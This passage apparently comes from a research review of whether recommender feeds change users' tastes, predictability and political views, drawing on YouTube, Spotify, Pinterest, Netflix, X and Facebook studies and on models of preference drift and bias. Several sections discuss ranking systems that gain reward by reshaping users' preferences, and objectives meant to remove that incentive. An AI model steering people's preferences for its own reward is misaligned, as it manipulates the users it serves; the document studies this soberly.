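where $p_{\text{click}}$ is the chance that the viewer clicks on the video when they come to it and $p_{\text{leave}}$ is the chance that they abandon the list at that point. $R_{\text{lift}}$ is the satisfaction the system expects from now on if they click, minus what it expects if they leave. It includes later visits and other parts of YouTube, with a discount for delay. A video that people rarely click on can rank highly if those who do click go on to watch more videos they like.

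This objective gives the system an incentive to change viewers if the change pays off quickly. The system trains on users' histories from the past few days, so it has no direct way to credit a video for a taste that takes a month to develop. The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. A second launch added 0.66%, but that gain came from more accurate modelling of when people abandon a list. If looking further ahead gained only about 0.2%, the part due to changing people must have been small during the test, as Freitas-Groff would expect. The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of looking further ahead, because the old formula's weights also came from an automated search.

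Wang and colleagues confirm that the ranker on YouTube's watch page still used reinforcement learning in 2026, with a reward based on what happens during a session. De Pasquale and colleagues, writing the same year, call such methods "largely experimental" and not yet widely deployed, which may be true of the industry as a whole but can't be true of YouTube. *RecoMind* (2025), which reports a deployment on a video streaming platform, calls moving from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning costly and risky.

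Kuaishou has worked on getting users to return the next day. *SaFRO* (2026) describes a ranking method for video search in its app, which has over 400 million daily users. The researchers tested the method in live experiments and on a simulator that predicts whether a user will return the next day. They compared it with two earlier reinforcement learning methods designed for retention.

Pinterest aims for retention over weeks without using reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) found that saving images and exploring a subject in depth during a session predicted whether occasional users would become regular ones, while skimming many subjects did not. They trained the ranker to predict the behaviour that did. Rewarding recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots later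 in the session raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. In an earlier experiment, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest trained a model on whether people came back to images they had saved, up to seven days later. The experiment ran for two months with about 12 million users in each group.

Pinterest also encourages a particular change in its users. When training its ranker, it gives double weight to items that people engage with outside their established interests, because it believes that people who find new uses for Pinterest stay longer. In a live test, the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%. Much as Russell predicted, the company is encouraging a change in behaviour because it expects to benefit. But people with more interests are probably harder to predict, which runs against his claim that recommenders make people more predictable.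 It also isn't clear that anyone's tastes changed, since many users may have discovered something they would always have liked.

Spotify has gone furthest in looking beyond immediate responses. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes work by Maystre and colleagues to optimise key parts of Spotify's recommender for listening over months. One model predicts whether someone will briefly try a podcast, album or playlist, and another predicts how strong a habit they will form of listening to it. Suppose 10% of people try one podcast when it is recommended, and they listen to it twice more on average, while 5% try another and listen six more times. Recommending the first leads to an average of 0.2 later listens, and recommending the second leads to 0.3. A system that counts later listens therefore recommends the second, although people are half as likely to try it. This gives up some immediate responses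 to get more later, as Russell's argument requires, although a weekly podcast habit may be what the listener wanted.

### Drift without planning

A feed can change people even when nothing rewards it for doing so, as Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender did. De Pasquale and colleagues give a simple example, in which $x$ is a person's interest in a topic, from 0 to 1, and $r$ is the stance of what the feed shows them. Each item moves the person part of the way towards it:

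$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\, r_t$$

The feed shows content with stance $r = 1$ to anyone above 0.5 and content with $r = 0$ to everyone else. If each item moves a person's view a tenth of the way toward its stance ($\alpha = 0.1$), two people who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach about 0.95 and 0.05 after 20 items. The rule only matches content to people's current views, without calculating later effects. If the feed instead picks a random stance for one item in five, someone who stays in the upper half settles at about 0.9 on average.

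The example assumes that people engage with content because it matches their views. De Pasquale and colleagues later measure engagement as $x$ times $r$. By that measure, the feed should show everyone $r = 1$, which would draw the whole population to the same extreme instead of splitting it. The direction of drift therefore depends on what makes people engage, and De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content that offends them.

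Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyse a more general model. A person's taste is a direction $p$, each item is a direction $q$, and the person's liking for the item is the cosine of the angle between them. After each recommendation, the new taste points in the direction of

$$p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\,q_t$$

where $\eta$ sets how impressionable the person is. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, in proportion to the strength of the feeling. If the feed keeps showing the same item, the tangent of the angle shrinks by a factor of $1+\eta$ each time. The table follows someone with an $\eta$ of 0.1 who starts out almost indifferent to the item.

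| Times shown | Angle between taste and item | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80° | 0.17 |
| 10 | 65° | 0.42 |
| 20 | 40° | 0.76 |
| 30 | 18° | 0.95 |
| 50 | 3° | 1.00 |

Dean and Morgenstern point out that getting high ratings is almost trivial in this model. The system can pick anything the person likes even slightly and keep recommending it until they love it. It needs no plan and no information about which tastes are easiest to satisfy.

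Dean and Morgenstern therefore turn to the harder problem of recommending things people like without changing their tastes. They do this by mixing items whose effects cancel out. For example, two items that lie 30° on either side of someone's taste pull it in opposite directions, and the person's liking for each is still 0.87. This requires a varied enough catalogue and a good estimate of the person's original taste, which is hard to get because every recommendation used to measure the taste also changes it.

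The model leaves out boredom, although Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people soon tire of very similar recommendations, which would push their tastes in the opposite direction. They also cite simulations with different assumptions. In Chaney and colleagues' model of algorithmic confounding, discussed in the previous section, users know only part of what they would enjoy. Jiang and colleagues model feedback between recommendations and preferences as a source of echo chambers and filter bubbles. In all these models, the size of the drift depends on numbers such as $\alpha$ and $\eta$, which researchers can only estimate through experiments on people.

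### Objectives that ignore influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to plan ahead without rewarding influence on the user. The designer marks some part of the world, such as a person's preferences, as *delicate*. Training then counts only the reward that an action produces through causal paths that avoid the delicate part.

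In the example with topics A and B, the system would score B's later showings at the click rate the person would have had if the feed hadn't changed their taste. That rate is 0.4, so B is worth 40 clicks over 100 items and A is worth 50. The system shows A, because the extra clicks from an acquired taste for B no longer count.

Calculating such a score requires a causal model that separates people's preferences, which the platform can't observe, from everything else that affects their clicks. The objective also doesn't reward welcome changes, such as an acquired taste for chess.

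Removing the incentive wouldn't prevent the kind of drift that Dean and Morgenstern describe, either. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change someone's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer having no incentive, because people should be free to change their minds when they come across good arguments. The outer loop could also bring the incentive back if a company trains several rankers this way and launches the one with the best retention, because retention reflects people's actual behaviour, including the effects of any change in taste.

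### What would settle the question

Platforms could partly answer this question by disclosing the discount factor, the length of the user histories in the training data, the metrics they use to decide which version to launch, and how long their tests last. Publishing the ranking weights, as X has done, reveals none of these.

The rest needs an experiment. YouTube already has most of what it would need to run one, since Wu and colleagues describe training many versions of the ranker at once on small slices of traffic. The company could adapt the experiment Freitas-Groff suggested, giving one random group of users the normal ranker and another the same ranker with a discount factor of 0. After several months, it would offer both groups the same selection of videos, chosen by neither ranker. If the groups chose differently, looking ahead had changed people in ways that myopic ranking did not.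 A third group with an unpersonalised feed would show how much the myopic ranker had changed people.

A variation on context swapping could show whether a ranker gains from such changes. The company would run the same two rankers but reassign users between them at random every day. If one ranker did better because it chose better videos in the moment, its advantage would remain, but if it did better because of lasting effects on users, those effects would spread to both rankers and the gap would shrink. Because users would move individually, both rankers would always have the same mix of people, which might avoid the problem that made context swapping fail on the simulated news site. A shrinking gap could still mean that people had grown more satisfied with YouTube, so the company would also need the comparison on identical videos to tell whether their tastes had changed.

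## Do people become more predictable, or change their tastes and views?

No published experiment seems to have directly measured whether a large feed makes its users easier to predict. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) says researchers have done only "a tiny amount of work" on predictability in recommender systems, and much of that work examines how accurate a recommender could be, not whether it changes people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders influence people's preferences in undesirable ways in practice. The available evidence covers three related questions: how varied people's choices are, whether recommendations influence their tastes, and whether feeds change their political views.

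### A ceiling on guessing

Researchers who study predictability often start with entropy and calculate the best accuracy that any guesser could reach. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews this method, which relies on a result called Fano's inequality. If someone's choices among $N$ options have an entropy of $H$ bits, the ceiling on accuracy is the number $\Pi$ that solves

$$H = -\Pi \log_2 \Pi - (1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

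For the person who picks four topics in the proportions 85, 5, 5 and 5, the ceiling is 85%, which can be reached by always guessing the favourite. For someone who splits their choices evenly between two of the four topics, the ceiling is 81%, although no guess based on those proportions is right more than half the time. According to the review, the traditional method systematically overestimates predictability in recommendation, and newer versions give more realistic limits.

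People can also look more predictable just because someone has watched them for longer. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* describes Krumme's analysis of electronic purchase records, which found that people's visits to shops are hard to predict in the short run but highly regular in the long run.

### Variety with and without personal recommendations

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a Spotify experiment that measured the entropy of people's choices. The paper analyses data on 852,937 premium users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the app. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users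 of the same gender, age group and country.

The group with personalised recommendations played 28.9% more podcasts than the other group. Among people who played at least one, the personalised group's listening was more concentrated in particular categories, with entropy 11.5% lower than the other group's.

Holtz and colleagues warn that the entropy comparison isn't causal, because the personalised shelf also affected who played podcasts. Suppose 100 people in each group would play podcasts anyway, with an average entropy of 0.9 bits, and the personalised shelf attracts another 20 people who each play only one true-crime podcast. Their entropy is zero, so the average falls to 0.75 bits even though nobody's listening has narrowed. Holtz and colleagues therefore separately estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast in either group, and found that personalisation lowered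 their entropy by about 0.1 bits. These people also played slightly fewer podcasts, which leaves less room for variety.

The difference also appeared outside the shelf, which disappeared once someone played or followed a podcast. Among people who played podcasts from places such as search or their own library, entropy was 3.3% lower in the personalised group. Holtz and colleagues think personalised recommendations may therefore affect preferences. But someone who finds a podcast on the shelf can later play the next episode from their library, which would produce the same figure without any change in taste.

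Experiments in online shops have found the opposite pattern. Lee and Hosanagar, cited by Holtz and colleagues, found that recommendations made purchases less varied overall, while individual customers' purchases stayed as varied as before or became more varied. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) lists the same result for two algorithms that recommend what similar customers bought. A third recommender, which reminded customers of items they had recently viewed, reduced variety overall but did not change how varied individual customers' purchases were.

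Holtz and colleagues use an example to show how a recommender can make people harder to predict individually but easier to predict as a group. Four customers each buy a different product, A, B, C or D, and then a recommender leads all four to buy both A and B. The entropy of each person's purchases rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the entropy of the whole group's purchases falls from 2 bits to 1. Someone who knows a customer well could predict every purchase before the recommender arrived, but only half of them afterwards. A stranger's accuracy rises from 25% to 50%.

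Netflix tested a better recommender against an older one on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at the company, report the results in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update. The updated recommender raised the number of different titles people played by 1.2% and shifted some viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles.

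| Experiment | What the researchers compared | One person's choices | Choices across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues (podcasts) | Personalised and popularity-based recommendations | Less varied | More varied |
| Lee and Hosanagar (shopping) | Recommendations and none | As varied or more so | Less varied |
| Aridor and colleagues (films and television) | Updated and frozen recommenders | More titles | More varied |

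Netflix also measured something close to predictability. Each time someone started a title from the home page, the researchers recorded the reciprocal of its row number, so a title in the first row counted as 1 and one in the second row as 1/2. The average was 0.1% higher with the updated recommender, so people chose titles from slightly nearer the top. Either the recommender had become better at predicting their choices or the viewers had become more predictable. The first explanation is more plausible, because the updates changed the recommender directly and people were watching a wider range of titles.

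Personalisation may not always narrow what people choose. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which fits a model to Netflix data, estimates that recommending titles at random would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase the variety of what people watch. *Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) examined a year of listening by about 9,000 users of a music streaming service and found that the link between recommendations and variety depended on the type of listener. It also found that popular French radio stations were usually more repetitive than the users' own listening.

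A company may lose money by narrowing its users' tastes. Holtz and colleagues describe a study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues, which found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety causes people to stay, a recommender optimized for retention could make its users less predictable. However, the data are observational, and people who love music may both listen more widely and be more willing to pay for it.

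### Feeds that narrow over time

Other researchers have followed users and found that the content they see becomes less varied over time. Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?* summarises an analysis by Piao and colleagues of more than 500 million records from a video platform and Microsoft News. Users at first saw topics such as celebrities, sport and animals, but gradually saw only a few of them. The researchers attribute this to algorithms that match new content to what people have already watched, and say that a thumbs-down and some random exploration can help people see more varied content again.

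The summary describes no comparison group, and people's choices can narrow without recommendations. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) recounts a study of the film site MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues. They found that the variety of content fell slightly over time, but less among people who followed the site's recommendations than among those who did not. Perhaps people explore when they first join a site and then settle into familiar choices. Anyone looking only at the people who followed recommendations would have blamed the recommender for the decline.

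Automated accounts let researchers study changes in the feed separately from changes in the user. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes software agents that imitate the habits of different kinds of user on Chinese short-video platforms. On Bilibili, new accounts received less and less varied videos. This is good evidence that the feed narrows in response to behaviour, but it can't show how the narrower feed affects a person.

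*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok users, found that they spend much of each day's viewing on a few topics but that those topics change frequently. This fits poorly with the idea that feeds steadily fix people's interests in place. The study's model could predict with 70% accuracy whether someone would watch more than 10% of a video. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people watch that much. If they did so for 65% of videos, always guessing "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

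### The study of Amazon's book ratings

Rystrøm tried to measure whether Amazon had made it harder for readers to change their tastes. The idea came from *Surveillance Capitalism*, in which Shoshana Zuboff argues, much as Russell does, that companies can predict behaviour most reliably by shaping it.

The study uses a measure called *Barrier-to-Exit*, which *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) first defined and tried out on MovieLens. It is supposed to capture how much effort a person must make before a system recognises that their preferences have changed. For each reader and each category of book, such as thrillers, Rystrøm calculated a score for each period,

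$$c_t = \sum_j m_j \times r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the reader's rating of book $j$, from one to five stars, and $m_j$ is how well the book fits the category, from 0 to 1. The reader's recent scores set an upper and a lower threshold, two standard deviations above and below their average. A reader has left a category when their score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, and the barrier is the sum of all the scores in between. Suppose one reader's thriller scores are 6, 5 and 4 between the two crossings, and another's are 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4. The barriers are 15 and 24, so by this measure the second reader found thrillers harder to leave.

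Rystrøm began with about 51 million ratings from 1998 to 2018. Adjusted for how many books people rated during each change, the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or roughly 43% over the twenty years.

That is a large rise but weak evidence about Amazon's recommender. The data contain no recommendations, and there is no comparison with readers who didn't get any. Ratings are also only a small part of what Amazon's system learns from, which includes purchases and browsing. If people started giving higher ratings, the scores between the two crossings would add up to more even if leaving a category were no harder.

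The measure also covers only people who managed to leave a category. To be included, users needed a long record of ratings and a clear change in them, which reduced the sample from some 15 million users to about 50,000. A reader whom Amazon's recommendations kept on thrillers permanently would never cross the lower threshold and so would be missing from the data. Rystrøm concludes that the study doesn't provide a "smoking gun" and asks for measures that cover all users and allow comparisons between commercial and non-commercial systems. If the barrier had risen just as fast on MovieLens, which is non-commercial, the commercial explanation would look much less likely.

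### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some recommenders show people a predicted rating, such as "we think you'd give this film four stars". Cosley, Lam and colleagues warned in *Is seeing believing?*, a 2003 conference paper, that the prediction could affect the rating people then gave, and that ratings swayed this way would be less useful for recommending things to others. Adomavicius and colleagues tested the idea in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* in 2013. Two of the experiments used television programmes and surveyed people immediately afterwards. Both teams found that people's ratings moved towards the prediction they were shown.

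Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the tendency of a judgement to drift towards a number the person has just seen. Suppose $o$ is the rating someone would have given without seeing a prediction, $p$ is the prediction and $w$ is the strength of the pull. The rating they give is

$$r = (1-w)\,o + w\,p$$

and the system's apparent error is

$$p - r = (1-w)(p-o)$$

If $w$ is 0.3 (an invented value), someone who would have given a film three stars gives it 3.3 after seeing a prediction of four. The prediction was off by one star, but the measured error is only 0.7. Every error shrinks by 30%, so the mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy, falls by 51%. The system appears far more accurate even though it is no better at predicting people's actual tastes.

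People usually rate a film once, so the 3.3 stays in the data and affects the predictions for viewers with similar tastes. If people kept rating the same film, the mistake would shrink each time. The next prediction would be 3.3, producing a rating of 3.09, and the one after that would be close to three. A platform could measure the problem by hiding predictions from a random share of users and calculating accuracy only on those users' ratings.

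A change in someone's ratings doesn't necessarily mean their taste has changed. They may enjoy a programme just as much as they would have anyway, but use the predicted rating to decide what four stars means. However, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, say earlier research had found that recommendations influence people's economic behaviour as well as their ratings, which suggests that recommendations affect more than how people use the scale. They studied whether different ways of displaying ratings could reduce the bias.

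People may also treat a prediction as information about an item. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) assumes that recommendations work by changing what people believe about an item's quality, and sets out to test this with a field experiment on MovieLens. If the assumption is right, someone who picks a film because the site predicts they will like it has the same tastes as before, but a new reason to think the film will suit them.

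Anchoring fits the second view better than Russell's, because people were prone to it before recommenders existed. It has limited relevance to a feed like X's, which doesn't show users its predictions.

### Political feeds

The best-known experiments on political views took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Other studies found little evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube or in Google's search results.

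Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning an algorithm off was the wrong test, because if a feed has already changed someone, switching it off may not change them back. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of turning the ranked feed on as well as off, without the company's help. They paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

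Switching on the algorithm made people's opinions more conservative. The table covers the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed before the study.

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Priority on issues Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
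| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

An index of all the policy and current-events questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, although that part of the experiment was three times as large. Neither change affected which party people supported or their *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other one.

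Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the posts in both feeds. A post in the ranked feed was about 20% more likely to be conservative and 3% more likely to be liberal than one in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often. People who switched to the ranked feed started following conservative activists, and people continue to see posts from accounts they follow after they turn the algorithm off. At the end of the study, these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

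This could explain why turning the algorithm off had so little effect, both on X and in the Meta experiment. Another possible explanation is that the people who started on X's chronological feed were unusual in ways that affected how they reacted, since they had chosen it over the default ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that they couldn't rule out differences in personality. They also never switched the newly exposed people back to the chronological feed, so nobody knows how long their new opinions lasted.

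The result counts against the strongest version of the third view, that feeds have no effect on what people think. It gives less support to Russell's argument, because a myopic ranker could have changed people's opinions in the same way. The ranked feed raised engagement, but by showing more engaging posts, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the change in people's opinions made them more profitable. Nobody measured whether they had become more predictable, either.

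Deliberately reranking a feed can also change how people feel about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues describe an experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, in which independent researchers used a browser extension to reorder X's ranked feed. Moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and hostility to the other party up or down changed people's affective polarisation. In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In a similar experiment in 2020, those who deactivated it reported fewer net votes for Trump, though this result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

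### Slow change and change that reaches everyone

An experiment of a few weeks can miss an effect that builds up slowly. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may move quickly while political identities take much longer. If a feed moved people's identities by 0.02 standard deviations every seven weeks, a study the size of the X study would probably not detect the shift, because the margin of error on that study's index was about four times as large. If the shifts simply added up, they would reach about 0.74 standard deviations after five years, a very large change.

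But effects also fade. If a fifth of the accumulated change wears off every seven weeks, the total can never exceed

$$\frac{0.02}{0.2} = 0.1 \text{ standard deviations}$$

however long people use the feed. A seven-week experiment would give almost the same result in both cases, so the large long-run effect is no more than a possibility until somebody measures the rate of fading.

Experiments that compare individuals also miss any change that reaches the comparison group. If politicians become angrier because anger does well on X, people who have never opened the app will hear the angrier speeches. Creators who adapt their videos to the algorithm, as Munger describes, also change what is available on the chronological feed. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) simulates an app that recommends places to visit, where the same problem arises.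 Sending one person to a café changes whom the other customers meet, including those who don't use the app, and a café that the app stops recommending may disappear for everybody.

None of this shows that slow or population-wide changes have happened. The same experiments would also miss a slow improvement, such as people gradually becoming better informed. A national trend wouldn't be enough evidence either, because politics has changed for many reasons since feeds arrived. Someone who thinks the real effect is larger than the experiments found needs evidence of the extra effect and a reason why the experiments would have missed it.

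### An experiment that would settle it

The YouTube experiment described earlier would test what a ranker gains from looking ahead. To find out whether feeds make people more predictable or change their tastes at all, researchers would need to recruit people who had not used the feed before, because the X study suggests that earlier exposure can hide the effect. They would randomly assign them to the normal feed, a feed of randomly chosen posts or no feed, and keep the groups going for at least a year. Carroll and colleagues use a random feed as their stand-in for natural change, and the group with no feed would show how much the random feed itself had influenced people.

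Every month, everyone would make 20 choices from the same sets of posts, without seeing predicted ratings. If the groups' choices came to differ, the feed would have changed what people choose. To measure predictability, the researchers would train a new model for each group on only these monthly choices, with the same number from each group, and test it on choices not used in training. Otherwise, the platform's users could look more predictable than everyone else just because the platform has long records of them.

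The experiment could be much smaller than Netflix's, which included more than 8 million people. For a rise in accuracy from 50% to 51% to be twice its standard error, each group would need about 20,000 independent choices. One person's choices aren't independent, because some people are easier to predict than others. If the results for any two choices by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, and each person made 20 choices, each group would need 4,800 people, or 96,000 choices.

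At the end of the year, the researchers would give everyone the random feed for three months and repeat the test. If the differences disappeared, the earlier feed had probably been triggering habits, whereas differences that remained would look more like new tastes. They would also ask people at the start how they wanted their tastes to change and compare the answers with what happened.

Measuring changes that reach everyone would require a different experiment, in which the platform introduced a new ranker in some towns but not others. This would still miss effects on national politics and on creators whose audiences are spread across many towns. It would also need many towns, because people in the same town influence one another, which makes the number of towns matter more than the number of users.

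## Does ranking by engagement reinforce existing biases?

Psychologists have found that people show more prejudice when they decide quickly, and many of the choices a feed records are quick. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) therefore predicted in *Automating Automaticity* that an algorithm trained on quick choices would favour a user's own group more than one trained on slow choices. They tested this in an experiment where people chose films, then in audits of Facebook in the United States and India. Their study is the most direct test of the second view as it applies to prejudice.

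### How haste could affect a ranking

A user's *own group* is the people who share the user's race, gender or religion, depending on the study, and everyone else is in the *out-group*. In Agan and colleagues' model, the chance that someone clicks on a post is

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{e^{u(1-bg)}}{1+e^{u(1-bg)}}$$

where $u$ is what the post is worth to the person on reflection, $g$ is 1 if its author is in the out-group and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the strength of the bias, which is larger when people choose quickly. If $u$ is 1, people click on an own-group post 73% of the time. They click on an equally valuable out-group post 71% of the time when $b$ is 0.1 and 65% of the time when $b$ is 0.4. A system that ranks by clicks puts the own-group post first in both cases, although on reflection the person would value the two equally.

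The formula is wrong for posts with less than an even chance of a click, which are nearly all the posts in a real feed. For these posts $u$ is negative, so a larger $b$ makes people more likely to click on the out-group post. Subtracting a fixed penalty from $u$ for out-group posts would fix this. The experiments don't depend on the formula.

An algorithm can also be more biased than its users. It predicts clicks on a new post from clicks on similar posts, so if people neglect some out-group posts, it ranks similar posts lower too. Because it pools data from many users, someone with no prejudice can get a feed that reflects other people's prejudices.

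*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) uses police searches to show that whether bias carries over depends on what the algorithm predicts. An algorithm that predicts whether officers will search someone inherits the officers' bias. But one that predicts whether a search will find anything, and trains only on people the officers searched, can reverse it. If officers search one group on weaker grounds, their searches of that group find something less often, so the algorithm rates the group as less suspicious.

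The same could happen in a feed. Suppose someone clicks on out-group members' videos only when the videos look exceptionally good. A model that predicts clicks will rank those videos low, but one that predicts satisfaction among people who clicked may rank them high, because the few that got clicks were unusually good. Multiplying the two predictions, much as Spotify does for podcasts, reintroduces the original bias.

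### The film experiments

In the first experiment, 981 people on the survey site Prolific each chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review, under a randomly chosen name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. A preference for films recommended by one's own group therefore couldn't reflect the quality of the films. The researchers told about half the participants that they had only five minutes, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others that they had plenty of time, 15 minutes, and showed them a slower clock.

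The second experiment repeated this with 753 white men. In each experiment, Agan and colleagues trained one algorithm on rushed choices and another on unhurried ones, then used both to rank films for a separate group of participants.

| Experiment | Condition | People's preference for own-group films | Algorithm's boost to own-group films |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unhurried | 0.9 percentage points | 1.0 places |
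| First | Rushed | 3.0 points | 2.7 places |
| Second | Unhurried | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |
| Second | Rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |

(The preferences come from the paper's regressions. Its text gives 1.4 and 3.1 points for the first experiment.)

Rushing people raised their preference for films recommended by reviewers from their own group by 2.1 points in the first experiment, with a standard error of 1.0, so the result is only just significant. In the second experiment, rushing lowered the preference by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 1.2. This doesn't confirm the first result, but it is consistent with it, because the margin of error includes a rise of about 2 points. The definition of own group may also have hidden an effect. Reviewers counted as own-group if they shared either the participant's race or gender, so a Black man's recommendation counted as own-group for a white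 man, and only about 15% of the films that participants saw had an out-group reviewer.

The algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured participants' own group more in both experiments, even though rushing did not increase this bias in participants' choices in the second. Agan and colleagues argue that algorithms can reveal biases too small to detect in people's choices, because predictions average away much of the noise. In their supporting simulation, own-group posts have a small real advantage, and a test on predicted clicks detects it with much less data than a test on actual clicks.

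However, with the simulation's settings, the same test would find a significant difference about 70% of the time even if neither group had a real advantage. The average gap between the groups is the same in predicted clicks as in actual clicks, but predicted clicks vary only a fifth as much, so a gap that arose by chance looks about five times as large relative to its standard error.

The film algorithms have a similar problem, because each one learned from a few hundred people, and any chance pattern in those people's choices could affect every ranking it produced. Users would have seen the slant in the second experiment's rankings, but the rankings are poor evidence that haste caused it.

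Agan (2025), in *Automating Automaticity*, registered a plan to repeat the test in a larger experiment, with 1,600 white men choosing five films each. That would be enough to detect an effect of 2.1 points. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

### When people choose from a slanted list

A third experiment tested whether a slanted ranking affects what people choose. Agan and colleagues rushed all 757 participants, who were again white men. Half saw the films in random order, and the other half saw them in the order produced by the algorithm trained on the second experiment's rushed choices. That algorithm ranked own-group films 8.3 places higher on average, nearly as big a boost as it gave to films in the person's favourite genre.

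Own-group reviewers had recommended 82% of the films people chose from the random list and 89% of those they chose from the algorithm's list. Part of the difference arose because the algorithm put own-group films near the top and most people stopped before the end, which raised the own-group share of the films they saw from 81% to 85%. People's preference for own-group films among those they saw also grew by 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Agan and colleagues call these two effects a "double penalty" for the out-group.

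The instructions may have contributed to the effect. People with the algorithm's list were told that the films were ordered by how much the researchers thought they would like them, which gave them a reason to trust the top of the list. The researchers didn't give participants a random list afterwards, so the experiment shows that a slanted order slants people's choices while they are using it, but not that it makes them more prejudiced.

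### The Facebook audits

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts, while its People You May Know feature suggests new friends. Agan and colleagues expected people to think harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to react to. If so, the algorithm behind the friend suggestions should be less biased.

A survey of 300 people checked the first part by asking how much mental effort they put into each kind of decision, how far they followed gut reactions and how many seconds they took. People reported more deliberation about friends on all nine measures, by between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations. The difference was a modest 0.22 on an index combining the measures, and this result relies on people knowing how automatic their own behaviour is.

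In the American audit, 662 Facebook users shared their screens with research assistants over Zoom in 2020. They went through the first 60 posts in their feeds and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to see each post written by a person, while the assistants recorded the poster's apparent race. Of these users, 436 also rated how familiar each person was in 60 friend suggestions. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about race. They ran the same audit in India with about 200 users, grouping people by religion, mainly Hindu or Muslim.

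The table shows how many places higher own-group content ranked than out-group content with the same rating. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Audit | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 (0.21) | −0.24 (0.22) |
| United States, reweighted to match the population | 1.19 (0.42) | 0.35 (0.45) |
| India | 1.11 (0.40) | 0.15 (0.35) |

For American users, a post ranked 1.69 places higher when the user's rating of it was one standard deviation higher. Posts by people of the user's own race got a boost about 70% as large. But users rated posts from their own group and other groups almost identically. This is good evidence that News Feed's ranking favored users' own groups in a way that users didn't say they wanted.

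The evidence that News Feed and People You May Know differ is weaker. The American participants were young and mostly women, and about 40% were Asian. When Agan and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the population, the margin of error for People You May Know included a bias as large as News Feed's. In India, the two products differed by 0.96 places. Assuming the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.53, so the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

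The products also differ in ways unrelated to haste. News Feed might favour close friends, who are more likely to be from the user's own group. Agan and colleagues found that own-group posts from non-relatives still ranked 1.16 places higher, but those friends also vary in closeness. The ratings of posts and friend suggestions also measured different things, since recognising someone isn't the same as wanting to be their friend. Finally, the audit measured the order of the first 60 suggestions, not whom Facebook had left out. People of the user's own race accounted for 59% of the suggestions and 60% of the posts, so the friend algorithm may have favoured them before the ranking began.

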